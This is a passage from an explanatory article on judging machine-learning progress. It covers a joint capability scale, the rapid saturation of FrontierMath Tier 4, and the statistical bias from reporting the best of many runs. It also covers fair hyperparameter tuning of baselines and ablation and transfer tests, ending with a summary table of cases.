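| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% |

Capability rises by the same amount at each step, but scores rise by 38, 10 and 2 points on the easy benchmark and by 10, 38 and 38 on the hard one. Someone who saw only the easy benchmark would conclude that progress was ending. Researchers can use the scores of models tested on both benchmarks to work out how much harder one is than the other. They can then compare a model from the easy benchmark's time with a much later one, even if the two were never given the same test.

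On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The researchers also found that the yearly rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 around April 2024. They treat this cautiously, because their method gave a false positive in 38% of simulations without any acceleration.

The scale has weaknesses too. It reduces a model's abilities to one number, which can hide differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. Wrong answers in the benchmarks still distort the scale, and it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because few models have scored well on them. It also needs each model's scores on at least four benchmarks. That would make it hard to apply to most of the record holders of 2020, since AlphaFold 2 could not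 take a language test and Noisy Student could only classify images.

### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is a recent example of a benchmark that quickly went from nearly impossible to saturated. The research organisation Epoch AI made it with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems and kept nearly all of them secret. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024.

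Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on research and turned the result into a question a computer could mark. By that July, all models together had solved only three of them, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
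|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | revised |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |

The January score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June scores come from its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98%.

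The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed seven. But faulty problems can explain only part of the rise, because the best model of July 2025 would have scored less than 50% even with credit for all 19.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that the number of tokens a model could use rose tenfold in November 2025, giving models longer to reason. This may have raised scores that winter, but most of the rise came later. Anthropic's models went from below 10% in early 2026 to 88% in June.

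A third worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Anthropic has no such access, so Claude Fable 5's score is good evidence that the problems had become solvable without that advantage. On the last problem to be solved, GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to the one that Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, had in mind. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

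Tier 4 can no longer rank the best models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 right answers on the 41 secret problems. henry gives Claude Fable 5's score as 90.2%, which matches 37. If GPT-6 Astra solved those same 37 and three more, the models differ on only three problems, and all three would favor the same model one time in four even if the models were equally good.

Other tests still separate the leading models. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the joint scale, with different units. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on software engineering Claude Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. FrontierMath's new set of open problems, which require a complete proof that a computer can check, also leaves plenty of room for improvement, since GPT-6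 Astra solved two of 68.

### Being the best of many runs

A benchmark with room to spare can still produce false gains. Suppose that retraining a network from different random starts gives scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. One researcher trains the network 20 times and publishes the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ runs is

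$$\mu + c_n \sigma,$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of runs.

| Runs | $c_n$ | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 points |

A researcher who trains the same network 20 times and reports only the best run can expect to show a gain of 0.56 points without having improved anything. If a rival trains the identical network once, the researcher will have the higher score 20 times in 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best.

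McNemar's test would not reveal the problem. The winning network may even be slightly better than average on new images, but anyone who retrains it should expect only average accuracy.

Reporting the average of several runs makes smaller gains credible. A lead must exceed about 0.8 points to be convincing with one run of each method, but only about 0.4 points with five runs of each. Akhtar and colleagues point to studies in which changing the random seed or the split of the data eliminated a language model's apparent lead, so the problem has continued since the image classifiers of 2020.

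When researchers try 20 different settings and report the best result, part of the gain is luck and part is a real improvement, because some settings are better. The old method might have gained just as much from the same search.

### Giving the old method the same chance

Before 2020, language modelling researchers were publishing one new network design after another, each with a better score than the LSTM. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis et al., 2017) used a program to search for good hyperparameters for the LSTM and two newer designs, one of which was itself the product of an automated search. After tuning, the standard LSTM beat the newer designs and set records on the Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 text collections.

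A second team reached the same conclusion independently. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) used a plain LSTM and a different training method, and beat the previous record by about one unit of perplexity on Penn Treebank but only 0.1 units on Wikitext-2. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss per token, so a perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely words.

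Melis and colleagues also wanted researchers to report how sensitive a model is to its settings. A design that works only within a narrow range of settings takes more effort to use, even if its best score is higher.

A method's best score depends on how many settings a researcher tries. For example, a simple method might average 80% across settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while a complicated one averages 79% with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one or two tries, the simple method can be expected to score higher. With 20 tries, the complicated one can be expected to reach 82.7% and the simple one 80.9%. Two papers that tuned the same methods by different amounts could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both could be correct.

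Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed that researchers plot the expected best validation score for every tuning budget, not just the score they ended up with. If a researcher has tried $N$ settings and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, $v_1, \ldots, v_N$, the estimate for a budget of $n$ tries is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

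The term in brackets is the probability that $v_i$ is the best of $n$ random draws from the list. When they applied the formula to published results, they found one comparison in which the baselines were tuned too little, and another in which about 18 days of computing on a graphics chip had not been reported.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) then showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same score to be drawn more than once. With three scores of 70, 72 and 74 and a budget of three tries, it gives 73.3, although the best score was 74. Drawing without repeats removes the bias.

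Equal tuning now often depends on the software around a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the test's standard software, it scored 62.7%. Both scores are useful, but only the second can be compared fairly with the scores of rivals that used the standard software.

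### Where the gain comes from and how far it carries

Equal tuning and repeated runs can show that a new system is better than an old one, but not whether its main idea caused the improvement. To test that, researchers remove or replace one part at a time and retrain, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer and DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. A part can matter even if removing it barely reduces performance, because other parts may overlap with it, as AlphaFold 2's sequence databases do.

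Testing on new data shows whether a gain depends on one particular set of examples. The strongest version is a blind test, such as CASP or TREC's 2019 search track. Relabeling old images, as was done for ImageNet, is a weaker check. Open problems in mathematics go further than blind tests because there is no known answer to leak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve several long-standing ones.

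Whether a technique's gain adds to the gains from other techniques matters most for small techniques. Large changes often replace older methods instead of being added to them, as AlphaFold 2 did in protein structure prediction.

A gain is also more useful if it carries over to other tasks or achieves the same result with less computation. BERT helped with search as well as GLUE, and EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. Savings in computation are easy to overlook because a leaderboard sorted by accuracy doesn't show them. Such a leaderboard ranks a method that beats the record by 0.1 points with ten times the computation above one that matches the record with a tenth of the computation.

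### Is tuning a kind of progress?

A researcher could fairly object that tuning deserves more credit. The tuned LSTM of 2017 set a record, and better training improved ResNet-50 and BERT without a new design. Someone who needs a working system has no reason to care whether the improvement came from an elegant idea or a better learning rate.

"Tuning" covers activities of very different value. Other people can reuse a training recipe that improves many networks. A learning rate that suits one network on one dataset helps only people who use that combination, and publishing the luckiest of 20 runs helps nobody. A good way to distinguish these cases is to test the result on new data and the method with other networks.

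The objection also doesn't justify the claims that failed in the retests. Those claims attributed the gain to a new loss function or a new kind of network. If the old method gains as much from the same tuning, the field has a better system but no evidence for the new idea, and researchers who build on that idea may waste years. In recommendation, the old methods were already better, so the field didn't even get a better system.

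Equal tuning can also be unfair to the new method. The usual settings of an old method may reflect years of work by many people, and giving both methods another 50 tries doesn't make up for that. BERT's first results in search were far ahead of tuned rivals, but a new idea that needs more work to beat the old one could lose an equally tuned comparison in its first year. Such a loss means that a gain hasn't been demonstrated yet, but the idea may still be useful.

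The table below applies these tests to the main cases. "Partly" means the gain shrank, held only on some datasets or had mixed causes. A dash means the test doesn't apply or there is too little evidence to judge. The entries for whole periods are rough, since they cover many papers of uneven quality.

| Case | Equal tuning | Larger than noise | Source isolated | New data | Additive | Transfer or lower cost |
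|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017–2020 | – | yes | partly | partly | – | yes |
| ImageNet, 2012–2017 | partly | yes | partly | yes | – | yes |
| ImageNet, 2018–2020 | – | yes | partly | partly | – | yes |
| New scoring rules for pruning | mostly no | often no | no | – | partly | no |
| New losses for image retrieval | partly | partly | yes | partly | – | partly |
| Neural recommenders up to 2018 | no, with one exception | – | no | – | – | no |
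| Neural search before BERT | mostly no | one of five | – | – | one of five | – |
| BERT in search | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes, but at higher cost |
| GLUE, 2018–2019 | partly | partly | partly | partly | – | yes |
| GPT-3 | – | yes | yes, mainly size | yes | – | yes, but at higher cost |
| AlphaFold 2 | – | yes | partly | yes | – | yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025–2026 | partly | yes | – | yes | – | partly |
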